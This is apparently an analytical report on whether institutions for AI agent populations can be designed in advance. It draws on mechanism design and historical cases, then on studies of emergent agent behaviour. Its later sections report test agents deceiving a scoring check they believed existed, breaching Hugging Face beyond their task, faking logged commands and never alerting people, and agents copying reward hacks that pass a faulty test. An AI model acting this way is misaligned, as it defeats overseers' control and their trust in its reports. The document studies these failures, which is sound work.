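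The designer can therefore predict, without knowing any bidder's value, that the hour will go to whoever values it most, at a price equal to the second-highest value. The dispersed facts Hayek described stay with the bidders and affect the outcome through their bids. The prediction also avoids Galla and Farmer's difficulty, since an agent that understands the auction doesn't need to track what its rivals are learning.

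Mechanism design can also show in advance that some goals are impossible under any rules. Suppose a seller would accept anything over $400 for a laptop, a buyer would pay up to $600, and each keeps that figure private. Vickrey's approach gets honest answers by charging the buyer the seller's minimum, $400, and paying the seller the buyer's maximum, $600. The trade goes ahead, but the marketplace loses $200. Ghoroghi cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that generalises the problem. When buyer and seller both have private values, and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile, no rules can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that nobody expects to lose by taking part, and that the marketplace needs no subsidy.

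### Two bidders who talk first

The prediction for the auction fails if Ana's and Ben's agents agree beforehand that Ben's agent will not bid. Ana's agent then wins against Cleo's $50 and pays $50 instead of $80. It passes half of the $30 saving to Ben's agent. Ana's side gains $35 instead of $20, Ben's side gains $15 instead of nothing, and the seller receives $30 less.

Ben's agent can't profit by breaking the agreement and bidding, because Ana's agent is still bidding $100. To win, Ben's agent would have to pay $100 for something worth $80 to Ben. The honest bidding that made the auction predictable also makes this deal stable. Only the side payment depends on trust, and agents that meet every day have good reason to pay it.

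The seller could recover $20 of the loss by setting a minimum price of $70. But to choose that price, the seller needs some idea of what the hour is worth to the bidders, since nobody would buy at a minimum of $110. The auction was attractive because the designer didn't need that knowledge, and collusion makes it necessary again.

The prediction therefore assumes that each bidder knows what the hour is worth to it, that its payoff comes only from this auction, with no side deals, and that it bids as the theory recommends. The last assumption is less safe than it looks for agents that learn by trial and error. If Ben's agent bids $95 against Ana's $100, it loses and pays nothing, so it gets no sign that the bid was a mistake.

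Many other mechanisms work only if the participants also share roughly the same beliefs about how likely various private values are. Ghoroghi warns that rules that reward honesty under one set of beliefs may not do so under another. Agents that have unrelated owners and trade new kinds of goods may not share such beliefs.

### What changes when the members are programs

The claim that facts can't reach the centre in time is much weaker for AI agents than it was for the firms of 1945. A platform can record every message and payment on it. It can store each half-empty ship separately, and an agent can report an idle machine the moment it finds one. But the log doesn't record what the agents' owners would have accepted. In the rigged auction, it would show a winning bid of $100, a losing bid of $50 and no bid from Ben's agent, and it would show the same if Ben had not wanted the hour. When agents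 deal with one another across several platforms, no platform has a complete record.

Designers can also copy an agent and run it from the same starting point under a two-day complaint period and a thirty-day one, which nobody can do with a person. Copying avoids part of Scott's problem, because a copy has the original's skills whether or not anyone can put them into words. But the designer needs the owner's private instructions and the agent's accumulated memory, which a business may refuse to hand over. Some of the know-how also concerns particular partners and is useless if those partners change.

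With enough copies of the agents, a designer can simulate a whole population before release, as Ruan and Zhang plan to do. If the population behaves chaotically, a single run can't predict the outcome, but a hundred runs might show that trading froze in eight of them. Planners of human institutions could seldom make such a prediction. Its value depends on how closely the simulated population resembles the one that actually forms. For example, a simulated auction in which the agents had no private channel would not have revealed Ana and Ben's deal. Ghoroghi makes the same point about digital twins, which are running simulations of physical systems such as buildings. These are also models, so they can have calibration errors and structural mistakes, and someone has to audit them.

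The claim that rules change behaviour is stronger for AI agents than for people. Members of a human institution adapt over years, but a new model can make the rehearsal out of date overnight. AI agents also learn faster. Galla and Farmer's players adapt in steps, and a step can take any amount of time. A thousand steps would take 19 years for traders who revised their prices weekly, but less than 17 hours for agents that revised theirs every minute. A rule that looked stable in a one-day trial may have had as much testing as a human rule gets in decades, or it may fail before the committee's next meeting.

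A constitution that software can interpret helps honest agents comply, but it also helps hostile agents look for gaps. Under OpenClaw's three-strikes rule, an attacker's agent could withdraw each malicious skill after two strikes and upload it again under another name. The registry could keep the threshold secret or vary it at random, but then a developer whose harmless skill disappeared would have more trouble finding out why.

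## The historical record of institutions planned in advance

If designers know as little as Hayek and Scott believed, most institutions planned in advance should have failed. Many did, but we can't estimate the failure rate from a list of famous failures. Scott chose catastrophes because he wanted to explain them, and historians seldom write about planned institutions that work, such as a pension fund that has run smoothly under the rules its founders drew up in 1950.

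Institutions also differ in how much they were planned. Designers borrow from older institutions, and their plans change as people carry them out. A case is evidence for or against blueprints only to the extent that someone specified the institution beforehand.

The verdict also depends on the goal and the period. Harrison, in *The Soviet Economy, 1917-1991* (2017), judges that Russia had an average economy by world standards both before and after the Soviet era, but that Soviet leaders succeeded in using the economy to build national power. That might count as success if the goal was military strength, but not if it was supplying consumer goods. Soviet output per head fell by about 40 per cent between 1989 and 1992, according to *Are Command Economies Unstable?* (2003), so a study ending in 1988 would give a much more favourable picture than one ending in 1992.

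Comparing the cases fairly requires knowing, for each one, what the designers specified, what they failed to foresee, whether anyone could revise the design, and what happened.

### Soviet central planning

The institutions of Soviet planning had no blueprint, although Soviet planning is the standard example of a failed one. Gregory describes in *The Dictator's Orders* a system "formed without a theoretical blueprint" by trial and error after Stalin began forced industrialisation in 1928. Gregory and Harrison (2005) point out in *Allocation under Dictatorship* that Marx, Engels and Lenin had given almost no attention to how a socialist economy would be organised.

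Soviet leaders specified results in advance, such as tonnes of pig iron and grain. The Politburo, a ruling committee of about ten people, set a few targets and the investment budget. The planning agency, Gosplan, turned these into national plans, and industrial ministries gave orders to factories. In the early 1930s Gosplan had about 900 staff, thirty of whom dealt with energy and electrification for the whole country.

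The targets were often impossible. In 1931, after engineers had reported that the Soviet Union could not produce 45 million tons of pig iron by 1937, Gosplan proposed 25 to 30 million. A few months later the Politburo cut the target for 1932 from 17 million tons to 9 or 10 million.

Soviet officials could revise targets too easily. Almost any superior could change a factory's plan at any time, so plans stayed marked "draft". Researchers searching the ministries' archives have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The minister for aviation complained in 1946 that one plan would be better than a plan changed twenty times. Factories often had to trade with one another without permission, in one case for a suitcase of cigarettes, to carry out their orders.

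Changing the system itself was much harder. Officials tried a serious decentralising reform as early as 1932, but it soon failed, and so did later reforms. Gregory and Harrison attribute much of the trouble to Stalin's refusal to bind himself by stable rules. Officials passed even trivial decisions upwards because a superior might reverse any decision they made, and one Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda.

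Punishment didn't make up for the missing rules. In 1947, eight ministries recorded almost a third of a million workers who had illegally left their jobs, but the courts convicted fewer than 55,000. The labour laws were also so broad that punctual workers could become criminals because their bus broke down. Workers who expected punishment whatever they did had little reason to work harder, and managers and workers covered for one another.

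Between 1928 and 1937, Soviet national output doubled and investment quadrupled, while the state held down consumption and millions starved in the famine of 1932–33. The system lasted in much the same form until 1991. In a later book, Gregory blames the system, especially the conflict between planners and producers, more than the people who ran it.

### The ratchet effect

One source of that conflict was that managers knew what their factories could produce and planners had to guess. The obvious basis for a guess was last year's output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. Because a good year then brings a harder target, managers have a reason to hold back production, which is known as the ratchet effect.

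Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes when supplies arrive on time and 105 when they don't. Its first target is 100 tonnes. The manager gets 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, nothing for missing it, and 20 roubles for each tonne above it. Whenever output exceeds the target, the planner raises the target to that output and never lowers it.

| Year | Supplies | Output at full effort | Bonus | Output when holding back | Bonus |
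|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 120 | 1,400 | 105 | 1,100 |
| 2 | Bad | 105 | 0 | 105 | 1,000 |
| 3 | Good | 120 | 1,000 | 105 | 1,000 |
| 4 | Bad | 105 | 0 | 105 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Good | 120 | 1,000 | 105 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 570 | 3,400 | 525 | 5,100 |

The manager earns 1,700 roubles more by holding back, and the state loses 45 tonnes, about 8 per cent of what the factory could have made. The factory meets its plan every year, so the planner never learns that it could make 120 tonnes.

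A promise to keep the target at 100 for five years would solve the problem, because the manager would work at full effort and earn 6,400 roubles. But once the planner has seen 120 tonnes in the first year, keeping the promise means paying bonuses for output that the planner could demand. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, observe that planners typically revise their schemes to use what they learn from a firm's performance. A promise not to do so is especially hard to believe from a dictator who won't be bound by any rule.

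The ratchet effect is weaker in some other settings. In laboratory experiments, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect when there was no competition in the labour market, but almost none when there was. Soviet factories lacked such competition because they had only one planner to work for. *The Ratchet Effect* (2024) analyses nine annual surveys of managers in firms. The managers' targets rose after a good year, but they found the new targets easier to meet than the old ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

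### Tanzania's villages

Villagisation in Tanzania was much closer to a blueprint, since officials decided where and how people would live before they moved. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farming families to move into villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and the families would farm partly in common. Few families volunteered, and in 1973 Nyerere made the move compulsory, with a deadline of 1976. Officials picked the sites, often along roads, and laid out the houses in rows. A 1975 law set a normal minimum of 250 households per village.

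At least five million people moved, some of them after officials had destroyed their houses. By 1977 the government counted about 13 million people in more than 7,000 villages, including many who had not moved far, or at all.

The planners had not considered why families lived apart. Scattered plots let a family match crops to different soils, watch its fields, and spread the risk of a local drought. In the new villages, many farmers had to walk a long way to usable land, while the land close by wore out. Harvests fell, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain in the mid-1970s, though a severe drought caused part of the shortfall.

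Villagers had no formal way to amend the scheme, but they changed it by neglecting the communal fields and, in later years, gradually moving back towards their old land. Villagisation failed as an agricultural policy. It did much better at putting children within reach of a school, and primary enrolment rose steeply during the decade.

### Laws copied from abroad

Legal history offers a larger and less selective sample. During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a few Western countries developed modern legal systems, and most other countries received theirs from these few, often as complete codes. For the receiving country, such a code resembles a blueprint because foreigners wrote it as a whole for a different society.

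In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared 49 countries. Ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their legal systems largely by themselves, and the other 39 had imported theirs. Berkowitz and colleagues called an import "receptive" if the country had adapted the law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Japan qualified because its drafters compared French and German models at length and left room for local custom. Colombia did not qualify because it copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and its few changes, such as dropping the rule that the state must approve new corporations, showed no sign that anyone had thought about the consequences.

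They measured how well legal institutions worked by combining survey ratings from 1980 to 1995 of court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks of expropriation and broken contracts. They then estimated how the way each country had received its law affected this measure, controlling for its legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Countries that were unreceptive to the law they imported scored 0.7 standard deviations lower than comparable countries, a gap that Berkowitz and colleagues call the transplant effect. Receptive importers scored as well as the ten countries that had developed their own law. Which law a country imported mattered less, although French law was associated with a score 0.48 standard deviations lower. The transplant effect was larger, at 0.87 standard deviations, with a different set of ratings from 1997–98.

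On one account, people use a law only if it makes sense to them. If they don't use it, they have no reason to pay for better courts, and judges and lawyers get little practice in improving it. In early twentieth-century China, for example, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained family businesses that raised money from relatives.

The estimates are less secure than they look, partly because the sample contains few similar countries to compare. Only four of the 28 unreceptive importers belonged to the OECD, while all but three of the other 21 countries did. Many of the 28 had also been colonies, and conquest harmed them in many ways besides imposing unfamiliar legal codes. Australia counts as receptive because the settlers who displaced its inhabitants already knew English law. The study is therefore better evidence that an imported design can work than of how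 much damage a poorly suited one does.

### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions, those of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. Their mean lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by year 18, and only 19 per cent could be expected to last 50 years. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years.

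They count a constitution as dead when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its own amendment procedure. In their theory, this usually happens because a president or other leader finds the rules in the way. The leader will probably change the rules lawfully if that is easy, but may discard the whole constitution if it is too hard. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937.

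The data fit this theory. After allowing for wars, coups, wealth and other factors, a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of reaching its fiftieth year, against 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if a court could review laws against them and, in democracies, if the public had ratified them.

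Elkins and colleagues expected long, detailed constitutions to last less time than short ones, but they lasted slightly longer. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), names specificity as one of three features that help a constitution endure, along with flexibility and inclusion. This suggests that detail in a blueprint does no harm as long as people can change it.

Easily amended constitutions may appear to last longer partly because some complete overhauls are counted as amendments. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times through the amendment procedure, and it is still counted as the same constitution. But such cases seem unusual. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions, compared with 0.53 between replacement constitutions and their predecessors.

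A bigger difficulty is that an institution can survive without succeeding. A constitution that lets each president extend the term limit may last for a century without restraining anyone. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian under nearly all of them, which suggests that the texts had little effect on how the country was run.

### Japan and West Germany

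The Japanese constitution of 1946 seems to be the best case for a blueprint that outsiders wrote in a hurry. In February of that year, the staff of the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, drafted it in about a week. It made the people sovereign, kept the emperor as a figurehead and renounced war. More than sixty years later, Japan had not amended it.

*Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, identifies 42 constitutions that countries adopted during a foreign occupation or within three years of its end. Their life expectancy was about 13 years, four years less than that of constitutions in general. Of the few that outlived the occupation, half were gone within two years.

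The draft was also less foreign than its origin suggests. Elkins and colleagues compared its provisions on rights with those of 63 constitutions in force then or earlier. The closest match was Japan's own Meiji constitution of 1889, and the American one came sixth. Japanese officials rejected a clause that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land, and they won a second chamber of parliament. Both houses passed the new text by a two-thirds vote under the Meiji constitution's own procedure for revision.

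MacArthur's staff could hardly have foreseen the party politics that kept the constitution in place. Conservatives wanted to revise it, especially the ban on armed forces, but never held the two-thirds of parliament they needed. The Socialists could block them but were too weak to pass changes of their own. Each side preferred the existing text to the risk of a new bargain. Japan therefore kept its hard-to-amend constitution, against the general trend, but practice changed. Since 1954 the country has had "Self-Defence Forces", and successive governments have interpreted the ban as allowing them.

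West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was more openly a revision of an earlier constitution. The occupying powers set some conditions and told the leaders of the German states to have a constitution written, but a council of 65 members elected by the state parliaments wrote it. The council started from the Weimar constitution of 1919 and tried to fix what had gone wrong with it. Under Weimar, hostile parties could unite to bring down a government even if they couldn't agree on another. The Basic Law lets parliament dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote.

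The drafters meant the Basic Law to last only until Germany was reunited. They didn't foresee that this would take four decades, or that by then West Germans would want to keep it. But they had included a clause that let other parts of Germany join, and East Germany used it in 1990. Parliament can amend most of the text by a two-thirds vote in both chambers and has done so more than sixty times, for example to create an army in the 1950s. A few principles, including human dignity and democracy, cannot be amended.

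### Matching doctors to hospitals

The American system that assigns new doctors to hospitals for training is one of the clearest successes of theory-based design. In the 1940s, hospitals competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation. When medical schools agreed to hold back students' records until a fixed date, hospitals began to demand answers within hours. In the early 1950s they set up a central clearing house. Students and hospitals ranked each other, and a fixed procedure produced the assignments.

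By the 1990s students suspected that the procedure favoured hospitals, and it worked badly for couples who wanted jobs in the same city. The economist Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson, whose firm ran the software, redesigned it. In their version, each student applies to their first choice. A hospital with ten places provisionally keeps the ten applicants it likes best and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. If an applicant it prefers applies later, it drops one it had kept. The process ends when no rejected student has anywhere left to apply. Without couples, it always reaches a stable result, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got, so nobody gains by making a private deal outside the system.

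With couples, a stable result may not exist. The designers had no theorem that predicted how often this would happen, so they ran the new procedure on rankings submitted in earlier years. It found a stable result every time, and it changed the assignments of only about one applicant in a thousand. The clearing house first used it in 1998.

Roth and Peranson had a narrow task, decades of data, and an institution that people already used. They specified every step in advance, but they were revising something that worked fairly well. The original clearing house of the 1950s was more novel, but it followed several years of failed rules about dates and deadlines.

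### The early Internet bodies

Ruan cites two early Internet organisations, the IETF and ICANN, as a precedent for designing institutions while a network is still young. Their origins are very different.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards, began in January 1986 as a meeting of 21 researchers. It has no formal members and takes no votes. Working groups look for "rough consensus" and give great weight to whether a proposal works when implemented. The founders specified little, and participants wrote down most of the procedures after years of practice. In 1992 a senior board backed a replacement for the Internet's basic protocol, but many engineers disliked the replacement and revolted. Participants then gave the job of choosing leaders to a committee drawn by lot from volunteers who regularly attended meetings. The IETF is therefore more a precedent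 for incremental reform than for blueprint design.

ICANN, which coordinates domain names and Internet addresses, was closer to a planned institution. In June 1998 the US government described the body it wanted, and ICANN was formed that autumn. It took over work that the computer scientist Jon Postel had overseen for years with a few colleagues. Under the original plan, ordinary Internet users would choose nearly half of the board.

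In 2000, internet users elected five ICANN directors in a worldwide online vote. About 34,000 people took part, out of several hundred million users, and national sign-up campaigns strongly influenced who could vote. Two years later, ICANN dropped the elections and had a nominating committee fill those seats. ICANN has succeeded in keeping domain names working, but its plan to give users the say it had promised them failed the first time it was tried, and the people who ran the organisation decided how to fix it.

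### The DAO

The DAO, the investment fund whose rules were smart contracts, is the closest precedent for Ruan's proposal. Investors bought tokens with ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and voted on which projects to fund. By the end of the sale in May 2016, they had invested about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million. Under the fund's terms, the code defined the arrangement, and any description in ordinary language was only an explanation.

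The code also protected minorities. An investor who disliked the majority's decisions could "split" and take a share of the money into a new fund. The flaw was in the order of the steps. In simplified form, the program did this:

1. Check how much the investor is owed.
2. Pay it.
3. Set the amount owed to zero.

The investor could be another program, which would run as soon as it received a payment. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another split. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so its records still showed the full amount as owed, and it paid again. An investor owed 100 ether who is paid twenty times this way collects 2,000. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

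Programmers had been discussing this type of bug that month, and a few days before the attack one of the fund's developers had assured investors that their money was safe. The attack took hours, but the DAO's procedure for moving to new code required at least two weeks of debate and then a vote of the token holders.

Another delay saved the money, because the code required funds taken in a split to stay in the new fund for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the blockchain's software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could get it back. This change, called a hard fork, took effect on 20 July, when most of those who ran the network adopted it. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger, and they kept running the old version as Ethereum Classic.

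The fork revealed powers that The DAO's terms did not mention. Developers could propose reversing a transaction, the operators of the network's computers could accept or reject the proposal, and currency exchanges could decide which version to call Ethereum. In an online poll, a large majority favoured the fork, but holders of only about 5% of all ether voted. No rule specified who was entitled to decide, how large a majority they needed or which losses justified a fork.

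### Incomplete contracts

Economists have a general explanation for such authority. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that contracts are costly to write and contingencies are often hard to foresee, so somebody ends up with discretion. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't settle what to do in every situation. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters largely because of this, since the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if a bakery leases an oven and a new law requires ovens to have filters, the lease may not specify who chooses the filter, in which case the oven's owner chooses by default.

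A program produces some result in every situation, but it is not a complete contract if the parties would have rejected some of those results. The DAO's code paid the attacker on request, which its investors would never have agreed to in advance. When an ordinary contract has a gap, the parties argue about it and a judge may ask what they intended, whereas code carries out the unintended result at once and any argument comes afterwards.

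A blueprint for AI agents will be incomplete in the same way, so it will leave some person or body with discretion. Its designers can only decide whether to name that person or body in advance. AgentCity, the design by Ruan and Zhang, names a panel of human adjudicators. In that respect it improves on The DAO, whose investors learned who had final authority only after they had lost their money.

### What carries over to software agents

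In these cases, rigidity seems to have done more harm than detail did. The medical match specifies every step and works well, and long constitutions outlast short ones. Most of the successful designs also revised something people already knew. When they introduced something new, it usually addressed a failure the designers had seen, as with Germany's rule for dismissing a chancellor. Villagisation and The DAO departed furthest from existing practice, and both ran into trouble almost immediately. The first part of ICANN to fail also had no predecessor.

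This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the successes had other advantages. Japan and West Germany had decades of peace and rapid growth, which would have helped almost any constitution. The evidence on amendment is the strongest because it covers hundreds of constitutions, but it shows only how long they lasted, not whether they produced good government.

The cases also differ in how much they can tell us about AI agents.

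| Case | What carries over | What is different for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet targets | An agent whose quota depends on its past output has a reason to hold back | Owners can move to a rival platform, and an operator may be able to test a copy of the agent |
| Tanzania's villages | An operator can impose a layout without knowing why members had arranged things otherwise | Most owners can leave |
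| Imported law | An institution needs members who want to use it and pay for it | Language models already know the basic principles of many legal systems |
| Constitutions | Rules that are too hard to change may be thrown out altogether | The members can change within months |
| Medical match | Theory and past data can support a detailed design for a narrow task | A new ecosystem has no past data, and its tasks vary |
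| The DAO | Code carries out its designers' mistakes, and unwritten authority fills the gaps | Agents can look for such mistakes continuously |

The transplant effect may be the weakest guide to agent ecosystems, because Berkowitz and colleagues attribute it partly to unfamiliarity with imported law, and an agent can read a new legal code in seconds. But they also attribute it to a lack of demand for that law, and demand depends on the agents' owners. If an owner sees no benefit in an imported court, an agent that knows the court's rules still won't bring it any cases or fees.

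A plan for agents would probably fare worse than constitutions have. A constitution that lasts 18 years has usually governed much the same population throughout, whereas OpenClaw went from its first version to a redesign for companies in less than a year. An amendment procedure that would suit a country could therefore be far too slow for agents.

Of these cases, The DAO is the most applicable to AI agents, but the way its theft was reversed may not work for them. All the stolen ether was on one ledger, in a fund that the attacker could not withdraw from for weeks, and the people who ran that ledger could agree to change it. If an agent steals money on one platform, converts it on a second and spends it on a third, no single group can reverse the theft.

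## Behaviour that AI agent populations developed unplanned

The history of human institutions can only suggest how software agents might affect a plan. By late 2026 there was also direct evidence from an accident inside an AI company, controlled experiments and sites where agents interact. For each case, it matters whether anyone had already described this kind of behaviour, whether anyone had predicted its form, scale or timing, and whether an institution in the published blueprints would have caught it.

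*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful list to check against. It sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with the same aim get in each other's way), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate in ways people don't want). It also names seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, security, and emergent agency, in which a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has alone.

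### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent gets a target program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents behind the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

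METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how AI agents improvised a message board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked from the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal service to install software, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board.

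The agents soon worked out the flags without using the intended flaws. They could have submitted the flags for full marks, but they believed that the scoring software would check their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI had never set up. One agent with a large budget assigned work to many others, which passed parts of it on.

On 11 July an agent found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where the agents hoped to learn how the scoring worked. The share of agents on the board who took part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent that day, and about 700 joined in total. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Most of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for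 reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Testing agents individually would have revealed part of this behaviour. OpenAI found afterwards that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings during training because this sometimes earned a reward. But the division of labour and the rush to join required other agents, and METR judges that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a long time.

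However, all the agents had the same owner and most had the same goal, so the group was not an agent ecosystem. Agents with rival owners would have had less reason to help one another.

### Rules the agents made for themselves

Within four days the agents had developed rules for working together. An agent could "own" a piece of shared work, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules could also be a formality. One agent allowed about forty seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal, then took the silence as consent.

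Some conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have invented mailboxes independently because the main list had grown too long, and this time others copied it. Agents began to sign important messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least nineteen published the keys needed to check their signatures. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature, a small case of decoupling.

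The board acquired roles, precedents, identity checks and a veto that nobody had designed. Several of these would have a place in Ruan's plan, but they mostly served the attack. One veto did protect an outsider. An agent asked permission to email a researcher from a compromised account, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Both agents were using a hacked system at the time. The case supports Ruan's view that institutions need sound values behind them, but it also suggests that agents can build working institutions faster than anyone can supply those values.

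Penalties such as a lost deposit would also hardly deter agents that have little left to lose. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help others. Some believed that seeing the flag had already ruined their chances, and "recruiters" sought out agents with little budget left. Penalties could still deter an agent's owner, whom Ruan's plan would charge.

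### What OpenAI had already seen

Smaller versions of this behaviour had appeared two months earlier, in May, when agents in training left notes for one another in the same service. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using the service this way. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI wiped the messages, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

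Even without a theory of agent societies, people could by then have expected agents to try to communicate again, but the scale was harder to foresee. Even after the attack became public, people thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones (Defense One, 2026).

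OpenAI had monitoring, as Ruan's plan requires, and it produced an alert eleven days before the main message board appeared. But OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Ruan's compulsory review after incidents could have failed for the same reason. The plan's membership rules, onboarding and courts would have helped even less, because they govern agents that enter a shared space, and these agents were not supposed to have one.

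OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a judgement in hindsight, but an operator can install such monitoring without designing a society of agents.

METR found that no agent alerted a person and that only three to six considered it. Some saw no way to report the problem, and others treated the message board as the proper authority.

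The incident also weakens the assumption that a platform's logs can be used to settle what happened. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent ran one command but made it look as though it had run another. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The alterations METR found were small tests, but METR relied on AI agents for much of its analysis and may have missed subtler ones. A court for AI agents would need records that the parties could not edit.

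### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents cite their peers in METR's transcripts, but the transcripts cannot establish how much the peers' example influenced them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the influence of peers' example in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, a total that counts an agent once for each round it took part in.

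Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. In a simplified example, the task is to add two numbers and the test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits code that returns 4, or reports the fault. A cheating agent violates its instructions by writing code that returns 5 when both inputs are 2.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could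 see an accepted cheat. How far cheating spreads therefore depends on the mix of models, and nobody controls that mix in an open ecosystem.

The first cheats had a different cause. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When 68 agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. The rule clearly changed the behaviour it governed, but this effect was not emergent, since a test of single agents with the full instructions would have revealed it.

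Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even a rejected entry showed them code that passed the test. If this holds for other offences, agents could learn how to commit an offence by reading the precedents of a court that publishes full details of each case.

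Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat. A designer who had tested only the second problem would have concluded that cheating doesn't spread.

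Seeing an accepted cheat could also affect an agent's later work. Among agents that had seen one, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Certifying only the model would therefore miss the effect of an agent's memory.

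Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down a numerical prediction and chose the number of agents using rates seen in an earlier experiment. Such predictions can be precise enough to be proved wrong, but making them requires earlier observations of similar agents.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Populations can also settle on a pattern that breaks no rule. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. In each pairing, each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining points if the two letters matched and losing points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five encounters but were not told that they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round.

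The group agreed on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had no measurable preference on their first move. An existing theory of conventions had predicted that the group would agree, but that every letter would be equally likely to win. The bias came from how agents responded to their memories. In a version with only the letters M and Q, agents with a particular history of two failed matches chose M with a probability of 0.848. With the letters swapped in that history, agents chose Q with a probability of only 0.451.

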